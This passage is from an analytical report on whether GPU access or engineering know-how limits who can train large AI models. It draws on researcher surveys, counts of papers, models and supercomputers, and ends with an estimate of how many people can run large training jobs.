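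Training after pre-training has also become more important. Epoch AI estimates that new methods for teaching models to reason could make up for a tenfold reduction in pre-training. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training matched $200 million of pre-training with older methods. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from V3. The company later said this took 80 hours on 512 GPUs and cost $294,000, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. That is about 41,000 GPU-hours, or 1.5% of the GPU-hours used for V3. At DeepSeek's usual rate of $2 per GPU-hour it would cost $82,000, so the $294,000 presumably includes other stages. With these newer methods, companies that had invested most in very large pre-training runs in 2024 could fall behind even if they ran them well.

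Management is harder to measure. Interconnects argues that training teams often fail because too many people want their work included in the final model, or because senior managers insist on a technical choice that the experiments don't support. It recommends keeping the core team small even as the company grows. A large budget could make such problems worse by letting a company hire more people than it can coordinate. That could explain Meta's case, but so could weaker data or a poor model design, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell these explanations apart.

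These examples are also a biased sample. People noticed DeepSeek because its result was unexpectedly good and Behemoth because its result was unexpectedly bad. Teams that did about as well as expected for their computing power are less interesting to write about, so the examples that get attention probably make chips look less important than they are.

### The feedback argument

Even if the cases can't isolate the effect of know-how, they can help explain who acquires it. Many faults appear only on large clusters, so people learn to fix them mainly by running large clusters. A company that already has one therefore trains better engineers and builds better software. That helps it produce better models, which attract customers, investors and new staff. Money from the customers and investors pays for the next cluster. If every step works, an early lead in GPUs can grow into one that competitors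 can't quickly close with money alone.

*What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024) contains an early version of this argument. One guest, the investor Alessio Fanelli, said that companies with the most GPUs attract the best people, and that more users then give them more data. The other, Shawn Wang, said that running clusters for very large models takes "hard-won expertise", some of it specific to one company's equipment. Someone who stole a model's parameters and the company's emails still wouldn't have all of that expertise.

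There is reasonable evidence that experience reduces the work needed to train a model. OpenAI's staff think a small group of them could repeat what once took a much larger one. Interconnects describes a more modest benefit for Tülu 3, an Ai2 project to improve finished models through further training. The project lasted about four months, and a team that had been doing this work continuously would have needed about a month less, though this wouldn't have changed the result much.

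GPUs also help organisations recruit. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek's job advertisements offered unlimited use of tens of thousands of them. Organisations with more GPUs may also pay researchers more, but the evidence for this is less clear. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China, but Patel and colleagues cite claims that DeepSeek offered some candidates more than $1.3 million.

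The step in the argument from cluster skill to better models is weaker. Meta had the skill and the money, but its models fell behind. Money from outside AI also matters more than the argument implies. Meta could pay for its clusters with advertising revenue and DeepSeek could rely on a hedge fund, so neither needed a leading model first. xAI went from nothing to a large cluster in about a year by raising money before it had much to sell. A company with enough money can therefore join the cycle at any point.

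### How knowledge reaches followers

The opposing argument is that rivals can learn what the leaders know without repeating all their work. Wang said that much of the knowledge spreads when former colleagues meet at parties in San Francisco. People also take it to new jobs, and California law makes it hard for employers to stop them from joining a competitor. The founding team of Mistral, a French company, included people who co-wrote Meta's first Llama paper, and its early models outperformed Llama models of the same size.

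Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, but in the same conversation Fanelli described Anthropic's models as no better than GPT-3.5 and thought the founders had been unable to reproduce GPT-4. The company now has one of the strongest models in the world. People who leave a leading company can apparently build a rival, but they need several years and enough computing power.

Papers help as well. DeepSeek described its communication methods in detail, and the Ai2 researcher behind Interconnects wrote that Ai2 was drawing on them for its own models. Patel and colleagues expected Western companies to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately. Repeating documented work can also take far fewer people than inventing it. Interconnects estimates that two to four engineers could apply the methods of Tülu 3, which had more than 20 authors, but this estimate is for the training that follows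 pre-training, which is easier for small teams. To reproduce DeepSeek-V3, others would have to reconstruct the training data and much of the code, which DeepSeek didn't release.

Epoch AI asked whether such learning could make up for having a tenth of a leading company's computing power. It considered three ways for followers to catch up:

| Way to catch up | Evidence that it works | Why it may not close the gap |
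|---|---|---|
| Inventing better methods | DeepSeek's attention design and training method for reasoning | Leaders can run more experiments and pay more for staff |
| Copying the leaders' methods | Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first | Leaders can copy followers too, and a new training run takes time |
| Training on the leaders' models' output | Distilled models match much larger ones on some tests | They often do worse on other tests, and leaders can restrict access |

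The second row is the most relevant to know-how. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with limited public information. Just knowing that something is possible may encourage others to put more effort into it. But even a company that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the leaders would keep working in the meantime. Followers that copy have also still had to do their own research. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

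Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably helps followers the most and could cut the computing they need several-fold, but that all three methods together are unlikely to make up for a tenfold gap. It admits that the evidence is thin. Know-how also matters less in its reasoning than in the feedback argument. It thinks followers can learn most methods within months and stay behind mainly because they have less computing power for experiments and training. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

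Hiring can also take knowledge away from organisations that are trying to catch up. Researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, but they also move in the other direction, and many leave universities for companies with far more GPUs. Each university then loses some of the people best able to use a cluster if the university got one.

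## Surveys: what researchers have and what they say holds them back

The leading companies employ a small share of the people who do AI research. Several groups have surveyed the wider field, mostly academics, about how many GPUs they can use and what limits their work. Replying was voluntary and some samples are small, so the percentages are rough.

### How many GPUs researchers have

The most detailed figures for language research date from 2021. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) collected 312 replies over 17 days that July, through Twitter and the mailing list of the field's main professional association. Students made up 39% of the sample, academic postdocs and group leaders 34%, and industry researchers 25%. Of the 229 people who gave a number of GPUs, 62% had fewer than eight. The 15 people with more than 100 each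 had 86% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs in the survey. Five people, or 2.2%, had 1,000 or more. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 5%.

Lee and colleagues describe those five as having enough GPUs to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. But the question was only how many GPUs were available to each researcher on average. The answers don't show whether anyone had used 1,000 GPUs on one job. Colleagues who share a cluster may also have counted the same GPUs twice.

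Khandelwal and colleagues chose to run their speed tests at Brown University on one to eight GPUs after surveying academics. They circulated the survey for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty academics from 35 institutions in several countries replied, about 60% of them PhD students. They were asked how many GPUs they could use for a project, and for how long. The typical answer was four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The highest option was "64+", so someone with 64 GPUs and someone with 10,000 would have given the same answer.

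Most respondents (85%) had no budget for cloud computing, so they could rarely rent more GPUs. Universities tend to buy machines instead, because a server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. At 41% of respondents' institutions, the cluster didn't support jobs on more than one node, so researchers there couldn't practise running them. Only 17% of respondents had run pre-training experiments, all on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

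With 50 replies, a figure like 41% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Researchers who are short of GPUs may also be more likely to answer a survey about GPUs. Averages hide big differences between institutions, too. A professor at a US liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs and no cluster. A Swiss respondent expected universities there to share 1,000 H100s soon, through the initiative that later produced the Apertus models. The Brown team checked and found that the number was 10,000.

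### What they say holds them back

Both surveys suggest that a lack of GPUs stops a lot of research. In 2021, 57% of respondents said a lack of computing resources had kept them from running an experiment important to one of their projects within the past year. In the Brown survey, 66% rated their access to GPUs at 3 or lower out of 5, where 3 meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that most respondents would run experiments that need more computing power if they had the hardware. That is a reasonable reading of what people wanted, but the questionnaire didn't test whether they could have run those experiments successfully.

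A larger survey seems to point the other way. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed AI researchers in the United States, mainly in June 2022 (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, *Resource Democratization*, 2024). CSET compiled about 27,000 email addresses of people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and added about 3,900 industry researchers found through LinkedIn. If it wrote to everyone on the list, fewer than 2% replied. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia and 29% in industry.

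The researchers rated computing, data and talent separately for the project they considered their most significant in the past five years. They also said what they would spend money on first if the budget for their current or latest project doubled.

| | Computing | Data | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the project's success | 52% | 51% | 90% |
| First priority if the budget doubled | about 20% | about 20% | 52% |

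Respondents also said they rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of computing. Over the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project because of insufficient computing. However, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project for that reason.

The survey shows that researchers value skilled people, but not which skills they lack, so the talent result does not establish that know-how about clusters is scarce. The question about importance covered any "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills", and the budget question combined hiring researchers with hiring programmers or engineers. A respondent who needed someone to plan data collection would count the same as one who needed an engineer to keep a 512-GPU job running.

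Accounts of this survey also give two different sample sizes. The original report, *The Main Resource is the Human* (Musser, Gelles and colleagues, 2023), gives more than 400 respondents, while the 2024 paper gives more than 500. The survey received 410 complete replies and 123 partial ones, and the 2024 paper counts all 533. The project's online repository, *Compute Survey 2022*, also has versions of the figures without the partial replies.

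In 2022, 59% of respondents strongly agreed that computing had driven AI progress over the previous decade, but only 40% expected it to do so over the next. More of them (53%) expected better algorithms to drive progress. These expectations look doubtful so far. Algorithms have helped, but the largest training jobs have since grown to 100,000 GPUs or more.

### Universities, companies and heavy users

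Neither of the surveys that included both industry and academic researchers found a simple divide between companies with GPUs and universities without them. Gelles and colleagues asked about the most computing-intensive project each person had worked on in the past five years. Academics had paid less for computing, but they reported about as many GPU-hours as industry researchers. Lee and colleagues found that researchers at large companies had more GPUs than others, but the differences between pairs of groups weren't statistically significant. They attributed most of the gap to a very few people with exceptionally many GPUs.

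However, GPU-hours don't account for how fast each GPU is. By the Brown team's figures, an A100 has more than four times the peak speed of an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU common in universities, yet an hour on either counts the same. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have used cheaper, slower chips. GPU-hours also don't show how many GPUs worked together. A project of 50,000 GPU-hours could use eight GPUs for about 260 days or 512 GPUs for about four days, and only the second involves a cluster.

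The surveys also can't show much about the leading developers. Of the 120 industry researchers who completed the CSET survey, 84 worked for companies with more than 500 employees, which could include banks as well as AI developers like OpenAI. The sample may not have included anyone from a team that trains on 10,000 GPUs. The two surveys do support the conclusion that most researchers in both industry and universities don't work at the scale of large clusters.

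The heaviest users of computing worried most about having enough of it in future, and the academics among them were the most worried. The heaviest users also changed their plans more often than others because they lacked computing. For this comparison, Gelles and colleagues combined the top two categories of use (50,001 to 500,000 GPU-hours, and more than 500,000) because so few people fell into them. DeepSeek-V3's final training run alone took 2.8 million GPU-hours.

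The survey also gives some reason to doubt that GPUs draw many academics into industry. CSET reports that most of the academics surveyed didn't name computing resources as a major factor that could make them leave. Heavy users of computing named this factor more often, but they are also the people a company training large models would most want to hire.

### Do researchers choose topics to fit their GPUs?

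Most Brown respondents seemed to want more GPUs, while most CSET respondents seemed to have bigger problems than a shortage of GPUs. Rebecca Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita suggested an explanation for their CSET results in an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024). They think academics with few GPUs have already adapted by choosing subfields and projects that need little computing, and no longer worry much about what they can't run.

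One respondent to the CSET survey described doing this on purpose, and saw "several lifetimes worth of projects" that didn't need such resources. The 2021 survey also offers some support, since researchers at small companies had some of the lowest numbers of GPUs but apparently the least trouble running their experiments. Adaptation would also explain why 43% of CSET respondents had never rejected a project for lack of computing, because they would not have considered projects that needed more than they had.

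Heavy users' worries also fit the argument, but they are weaker evidence because people who need more computing are more likely to run short of it, whether or not anyone else has adapted.

Adaptation isn't the whole explanation. The Brown respondents could choose their topics too, and most of them used their GPUs for modest work, such as fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or training small models. Yet two thirds still couldn't run everything they wanted to, or had trouble doing so.

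Even without this argument, much of the conflict disappears, because the two teams asked different questions. The Brown team asked only about GPUs, while the CSET team mostly asked how computing compared with data and people. A professor who wants 20 more GPUs but needs two more students even more urgently could answer both surveys honestly and count toward both headline results. When the CSET team asked directly about insufficient computing, 76% said they had revised projects because of it, similar to the 66% in the Brown survey who were dissatisfied.

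Timing and sampling probably matter too. The CSET team finished its survey in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and interest in large language models soared. Most Brown respondents were PhD students, who have had less time to settle into a subfield than the published authors on CSET's list. Gelles and Kinoshita allow for this in their AIhub interview, saying that the next group of researchers might still benefit from more computing.

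So researchers probably adapt, but the surveys don't show how much difference it makes. A better test would follow the same people before and after they got more GPUs to see whether they changed topics. Gelles and colleagues suspect that heavy users would be the most eager to use new resources. If so, offering computing to everyone could widen the gap between heavy users and other researchers.

If the argument is right, surveys also underestimate the lack of know-how, because someone who has never planned a job on hundreds of GPUs has no reason to name cluster skills as an obstacle. Musser, the lead author of the original CSET report, has urged AI commentators to make sure their policy proposals suit the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models". That is sensible advice for research policy in general, but those unusual models are the ones that need large clusters,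 so the average AI researcher's views are weak evidence of how hard such models are to train.

### More recent surveys

Few newer surveys cover the same topics. Hao, Huang and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors for *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), alongside a larger study of GPU use in published papers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) still relies on 2024 figures that match the Brown survey's: about four GPUs per academic, and 85% without a cloud budget.

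A university that has bought new chips since April 2024 may be able to train much larger models with the same number of GPUs, because four B300s have about the same peak speed as 29 A100s. The leading developers have advanced even further. The old figures are therefore a poor guide to what academics can train, though they still give a reasonable idea of how few can use a cluster.

In November 2026, the UK government published a newer study by the consultancy Technopolis, which estimates the country's demand for AI computing, partly from a survey of users. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that almost half of those users worked on local or private clusters, and that companies relied heavily on commercial cloud services. National facilities provided just under a third of the computing that academics used. That is much more than the Brown survey would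 suggest, but Technopolis warns that the way it invited replies probably drew too many from people who already used national facilities.

In its questionnaire, *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, DSIT (then the UK's science ministry) asked each organisation or research group for a single reply. A group of three people and a company of 3,000 would each count once, so the results can't show how many people work at any given scale. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, also invited replies in its *Call for input*, which may have brought in more companies.

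Technopolis estimates current UK demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, or about 4 million H100s running around the clock, and expects it to reach 1.1 trillion by 2031. These totals don't distinguish one job on 10,000 GPUs from 10,000 single-GPU jobs, though only the large job requires a team that can run a large cluster.

### How to ask about know-how

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* also raises the question of whether researchers at institutions with fewer resources know how to use national computing facilities. None of these surveys answers this well. The table shows what comes closest to an answer in each.

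| Survey | Who replied | Closest question or topic |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, July 2021 | 312 language researchers | How many GPUs are available to you? |
| Gelles and colleagues, mainly June 2022 | 533 US AI researchers | How many GPU-hours did your most computing-intensive project use? |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, April 2024 | 50 academics | What is the largest model you have pre-trained from scratch? |
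| Technopolis, published November 2026 | UK organisations and research groups | A section on access and barriers |

The Brown question is the most useful of these, but an expert and a beginner with four GPUs each might both name a small model. Khandelwal and colleagues write that there "appears to be an expertise gap" in larger-scale training. They may well be right, but their survey didn't measure that gap.

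When Gelles and colleagues asked in the CSET survey which government resources would be useful, 268 people chose computing and 148 chose technical staff. Perhaps most felt able to use a larger machine without help, or perhaps they had never tried one and didn't know what help they would need. A few respondents asked for technical support in the written comments. One said that AI computing systems were so poorly standardised that moving to a government system would require staff to manage the change.

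Surveyors could ask, "What is the largest number of GPUs on which you have personally kept one training job running for at least a week?" This would be better than asking people whether they could run a job on 512 GPUs, because those who had never tried would have to guess. Surveyors could then ask how many GPUs the person could have used for that long in the past year. Together, the two answers would distinguish access from know-how, here with 64 GPUs as the dividing line.

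| | Has run such a job on 64 or more GPUs | Has not |
|---|---|---|
| Could use 64 or more now | Has both access and experience | May lack know-how, or may not need a cluster |
| Could not | Has experience but lacks access | Lacks access, and know-how is untested |

People in the lower left could benefit from a grant of computing time almost immediately. A survey would need to ask those in the upper right whether they had tried and failed or had never had a reason to try. It would also help to ask who found the cause when a job broke, since someone can launch a large job and leave all the difficult work to the cluster's engineers.

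A practical test would be more reliable still. Surveyors could describe a job whose MFU slowly declines but recovers after every restart, as Imbue's did, and ask what the respondent would check first. Or they could give several teams the same GPUs and model for a day and compare the results.

A Dutch competition to predict who would have a child offers a small example of directly observing whether researchers can use the GPUs available to them. According to *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026), three teams needed GPUs and used a secure supercomputer with four A100s per node. One of them never produced a valid entry, mainly because of complications with that system. Even using several GPUs on one node required extra configuration. A survey of access alone would have counted all three teams as having the GPUs they needed. Three teams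 are far too few to give a failure rate, though, and some of the trouble may have come from the secure environment.

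## Counting papers, models, machines and people

Survey results depend on who replies. Records of published papers, released models and computing centres avoid this problem, although each covers only part of the field. None lists the people who keep large training jobs running, but together they put rough limits on their number.

### Papers

Hao and colleagues started with 34,828 papers accepted by eight leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2024. They searched the titles and abstracts and found 5,889 papers about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract the number of GPUs from these papers. The median was four GPUs and the mean was 46.

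A few papers with very large numbers must have pulled up the mean. The standard deviation, about 933, shows how large at least one of them was. In any list of positive numbers, the largest is at least as big as the average of the squares divided by the average:

$$\frac{933^2 + 46.4^2}{46.4} \approx 18{,}800$$

So the calculation included at least one paper with a figure of 18,800 GPUs or more, which is more than Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. The paper may really describe a job that big, or GPT-4o mini may have misread a number, for instance by taking GPU-hours for GPUs. Hao and colleagues ran the extraction ten times and kept the most common answer, but they warn that errors may remain. About 1,000 papers gave a number, so this one paper accounts for roughly 40% of the mean. The median is much more reliable, because a single wrong number hardly affects it.

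The same figures show that at most six or seven of the papers that gave a number could have used a large cluster. A thousand papers with a mean of 46 GPUs used about 46,000 in total. The largest used 18,800, and the rest would be enough for only five more papers with over 5,000 GPUs each.

However, the software found a GPU count in only about one paper in six. To check its accuracy, two researchers read 312 papers whose first authors had answered the team's survey. They found a count in 172, while GPT-4o mini had found one in only 116. The authors could give a count for 288, so most of the papers that didn't state one had still used GPUs.

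The GPU counts printed in papers also tend to be low. Hao and colleagues could compare the paper with the author's survey answer in 140 cases. In 65 (46%) the author had used more GPUs than the paper showed, in 21 fewer, and in 54 the same number. Some authors said they had left experiments out of the paper, or had used several set-ups and described only one. The true median may be somewhat above four, but an author who used eight GPUs and printed four was still working at research scale. In both the papers and the survey answers, most projects used one to eight GPUs. A count can also make a job look bigger than it was, because an author who reports eight GPUs may have used them for eight separate experiments.

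Most of these papers had little need for a cluster. Nearly half studied how finished models behave or how to run them, 36% dealt with further training, and only 13% dealt with pre-training, which used significantly more GPUs than the rest. The Conference on Language Modeling reminds its reviewers that "most researchers do not have access to large-scale compute" and asks them to take a chance on results from small models.

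Conference papers are a poor guide to the leading developers, which publish little about how they train their models. The papers may also under-represent engineers, because only 1.5% of them presented software tools or infrastructure, and keeping a training job running on thousands of GPUs is mostly that kind of work.

### Models

Released models can be counted even if their developers publish no paper. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 650 notable models, meaning ones that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task. Among the quarter of models that used the most computing for their period, the share built by academic groups alone fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Companies alone built 81% of that top quarter in 2022. Of that year's 23 models with more than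 a billion parameters, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

Besiroglu and colleagues name a lack of engineering expertise as one cause of the decline. They argue that a large cluster needs dedicated staff, while PhD students usually work alone or in small teams. In Hao's survey, a median of four people really contributed to each project, which fits this description. But Besiroglu and colleagues also mention a lack of funding, companies' easier access to data centres, and academics' wider range of interests. Any of these could have produced the decline, so the decline isn't evidence that know-how in particular was missing.

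The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a yearly statistical review from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 notable models for 2025. Companies built 87 of them (92%), universities built one, five were joint projects, and two came from other kinds of organisation. Academia's 1% share is not directly comparable with the earlier 10%, because Stanford HAI counts all notable models and Besiroglu and colleagues counted only the largest quarter. A quarter of 95 is about 24, so even if the one academic model was among the largest, academia's share on the older measure would be about 4%.

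OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95 models. The count depends on which models Epoch AI, which maintains the underlying list, considers notable, and Stanford HAI warns that it isn't a census. The list has only two European models for 2025, one British and one French. It leaves out the Swiss model Apertus, which was trained on up to 4,096 GPUs. A list of notable models will miss a lot of the models trained on mid-size clusters.

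Epoch AI also tracks models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. By mid-2025 it had found 33, from 12 developers.

| Developer | Models above 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 |
| Google | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu AI | 2 each |
| ByteDance, NVIDIA, Huawei, Aramco | 1 each |

None of the 12 developers is a university. Most developers don't publish how much computing they used, so many of the figures are estimates. Some are based on the model's test scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models with known totals. Ten of the 33 entries are labelled speculative, and a further 22 models might belong on the list. Some of the speculative entries were included partly because the developer owned enough GPUs, which comes close to assuming that the best-equipped companies train the largest models. The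 number of developers is more reliable than the number of models, because all ten speculative entries belong to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which would be on the list without them.

A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes 6.9 million GPU-hours, or about 3,200 H100s for three months, at the speed Meta reached with Llama 3 (400 trillion operations a second per GPU). The threshold is therefore close to the boundary between mid-size and large clusters, and newer chips need fewer GPUs to reach it. It also keeps some very capable teams off the list, including DeepSeek, whose V3 took only 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

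An older count, by Rahman, Owen and You in *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024), uses a threshold a hundred times lower: 10²³ operations, which 64 H100s could complete in about 45 days. They found 81 models above it. Companies built 71 of these, companies and universities together built six, universities alone built two, and government institutions built two. More than 40 of the 81 came out in 2023, so the group was growing quickly. Another 86 models might have passed the threshold but lacked confirmed details, and Rahman and colleagues noted that developers may keep some large models secret. They thought it would be useful to know how many organisations could train such models, but did not try to answer that question.

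### Machines

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies' share of the total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in early 2025. The share of governments and universities fell below 20%.

The data covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, because many owners disclose nothing. Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is still broadly representative. They included a system only if, when it opened, it had at least 1% of the leading system's performance. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 of those chips. Most university clusters are smaller than that, so the remaining public share consists largely of big government machines and is a poor guide to what a typical university has.

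A cluster's owners and users can also be different, since companies rent GPUs to anyone who can pay. Some of these systems may never have trained a large model. Epoch AI, which published the data, notes that some owners built their clusters for work unrelated to AI, or without a network fast enough for the most demanding AI jobs. It has since replaced the data with a newer database of data centres.

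Universities are adding computing capacity more slowly than companies. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 50 leading US research institutions and estimates that their capacity grows by about 18% a year, compared with 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. If those rates held for five years, university capacity would slightly more than double, while companies' capacity would grow 18-fold. One of the larger academic purchases in the survey is a $45 million system at Texas A&M University with 760 GPUs.

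Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, has one of the largest academic clusters in the United States. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) gives its size as 1,144 GPUs, including 384 H100s and 424 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. That is slightly more than a quarter of the number in Imbue's cluster. According to Stanford HAI, worldwide capacity is equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, so the Kempner cluster makes up less than 0.01% of it. Harvard is considering spending about $25 million on a second cluster of similar size for the whole university.

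### Sizes of jobs

The Kempner Institute's 1,144-GPU cluster could run a mid-size job, but its standard rules limit each user to 16 GPUs at a time and each account, which several users may share, to 96. Under these limits, a researcher working alone could only run research-scale jobs, and a group would only just reach mid-size by using its whole allowance on one job. The institute may make exceptions. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs it, told The Harvard Crimson that projects using many GPUs for months had been largely absent from academia and "definitely absent from Harvard". He expected a bigger shared cluster to make them possible.

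The rules make sense for the institute, because 71 people can each use 16 GPUs at once and Sabatini describes demand for GPUs as "essentially infinite". But under these rules, the number of GPUs in a building is a poor guide to how many people there have trained on a cluster.

Job logs are the most direct evidence because they record what people ran, not just what they could have run. In the company logs described earlier, more than 40% of jobs on Meta's RSC-1 used a single GPU, while the 3,079 ByteDance jobs of at least 128 GPUs averaged about 20 a day. Mid-size jobs were evidently routine at ByteDance in early 2024, when four GPUs were typical for an academic.

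Even in a complete log, the number of jobs would be a poor guide to the number of people. The longest stage of Apertus's main run took 65 separate jobs, and one job at Meta restarted 35 times. A better measure would be the number of users whose training jobs had run on 64 or more GPUs for at least a week in total. A supercomputing centre could count them, since its scheduling software records who submitted each job, how many nodes it used and how long it ran. The centre would have to separate AI training from physics simulations, which also use thousands of GPUs. The count would also miss engineers who repair other people's jobs but never submit their own.

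### "A couple of hundred people"

In The Blaze's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?*, the engineer Stephen Pimentel quotes a widely circulated estimate by the entrepreneur Naveen Rao that perhaps "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the deep expertise to train cutting-edge models. Pimentel doesn't say when or in what context Rao said this.

The remark comes from a Wall Street Journal article of 27 March 2024, which OODA Loop and Slashdot both excerpted. Rao, then head of generative AI at the data company Databricks, was talking about hiring. Databricks had no trouble finding software engineers, but it struggled to find people who had trained large language models from scratch or could help with difficult problems such as hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. Rao thought perhaps a couple of hundred people were qualified.

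That claim is looser than the one Pimentel repeats. It includes people who could make a model more truthful but may never have used a large cluster, and it doesn't require anyone to have worked on a leading model. Rao was also describing people Databricks would want to hire. A competent engineer who had kept one part of a large job running might not have met that standard.

Nine months later, an interviewer for The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024) asked Rao whether fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model, and Rao replied, "Yeah." The interviewer supplied the figure of 1,000, and Rao's answer is consistent with the earlier figure of 200.

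Rao, the person most often quoted on this shortage, said in the same interview that scaling up a model is really a matter of "infrastructure talent" rather than AI talent, and that the number of people who can build and manage the infrastructure was growing. He considered top researchers scarcer, and compared the search for one to looking for LeBron James.

Rao was in a good position to judge. His previous company, MosaicML, trained language models, and he sold it to Databricks for $1.3 billion in 2023. But he saw the market as an employer competing for staff, and he didn't explain how he arrived at either answer.

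The records suggest that a couple of hundred was too low even in March 2024, if it meant everyone who had helped to train a large language model from scratch. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, and its 2023 report on GPT-4 had about 280. Many of the 280 worked on testing, safety or the finished product, so not all of them count as having trained the model. But OpenAI was only one developer. Nine days after the Journal's article, Rahman and colleagues published their list of 81 large models. Two hundred people would be about 2.5 per model, which is possible only if the same few people had trained most of them.

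### An estimate of the number of people

A rough estimate can multiply the number of organisations by the number of people in each who do the relevant work, which is choosing how to divide a job among GPUs, finding settings that work at full size, tracing faults, or keeping the job running. This excludes people who only prepare data, test the finished model or maintain the building. The low and high values below are guesses at the lowest and highest numbers the evidence allows, and each middle value is roughly their geometric mean.

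For large clusters, with more than 5,000 GPUs on one job, the estimate looks like this:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| People in each | 20 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 200 | 1,200 | 6,000 |

The estimate of the number of organisations starts from the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list. The low value applies if a few of them have stopped training at this scale or never reached it. Inflection, for example, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. The high value applies if each of the 22 undecided models adds a new developer, bringing the total to 34, and a few more developers have joined since mid-2025.

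The number of people in each is harder to estimate. The low value, 20, is close to the 23 people who wrote the engineering account of the first Apertus campaign, which used slightly fewer than 5,000 GPUs. The high value is 150. DeepSeek-V3 had 139 technical authors, and hundreds of people worked on GPT-4.5 at times. Both figures include people who worked on data or model design, so 150 is probably too high as an average, though the largest companies may well exceed it. OpenAI's staff thought five to ten people could train GPT-4 again, but that would be too few for a new model.

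Two groups of people work on mid-size jobs. One group is at organisations that never run anything larger. The other is researchers at the large developers, who test ideas at this scale before anyone uses them in a bigger run.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations that only run mid-size jobs | 100 | 300 | 750 |
| People in each | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Subtotal | 500 | 4,500 | 30,000 |
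| Organisations with large clusters | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| People in each who run mid-size jobs | 50 | 100 | 300 |
| Subtotal | 500 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 6,500 | 42,000 |

The low value of 100 organisations takes into account the 81 models trained with more than 10²³ operations as of April 2024, and another 86 that may have been. Some developers had built several of these models, but others have entered the field since. The high value comes from Hao and colleagues' survey of foundation-model papers, which had senior authors at 611 academic institutions and 163 companies. It assumes that nearly all of these organisations have run at least one mid-size job. That is very unlikely for the universities, because the typical paper used four GPUs, but the survey also leaves out companies that don't publish.

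The low estimate of five people per organisation is just above the median of four contributors in Hao's survey. The high estimate of forty is more than the 23 core members of the second Apertus campaign. A university with one active group would be near five, and a national laboratory closer to forty.

ByteDance's log of 3,079 jobs provides an estimate of the second group's size. About 300 people were involved if each started 10 jobs, or about 50 if each started 60. The middle value of 100 is closer to the low end because ByteDance is bigger than most AI developers.

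The extremes are less likely than the middle, because they require every guess to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, combining them on a ratio scale narrows the totals to about 300 to 4,000 people for large clusters and 3,000 to 20,000 for mid-size ones. But the errors may not be independent, because too strict a definition of the work would probably produce an undercount in every organisation.

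The estimate depends more on how the work is defined than on the number of organisations. If only people who could lead the training of a new model count, and each of 20 organisations has five to ten of them, the total is 100 to 200, which matches Rao's first answer. If everyone named on a model's report counts, and each organisation's report names as many people as GPT-4's, the total is 5,600. People who disagree about whether "hundreds" or "thousands" can train at this scale may be thinking of different jobs.

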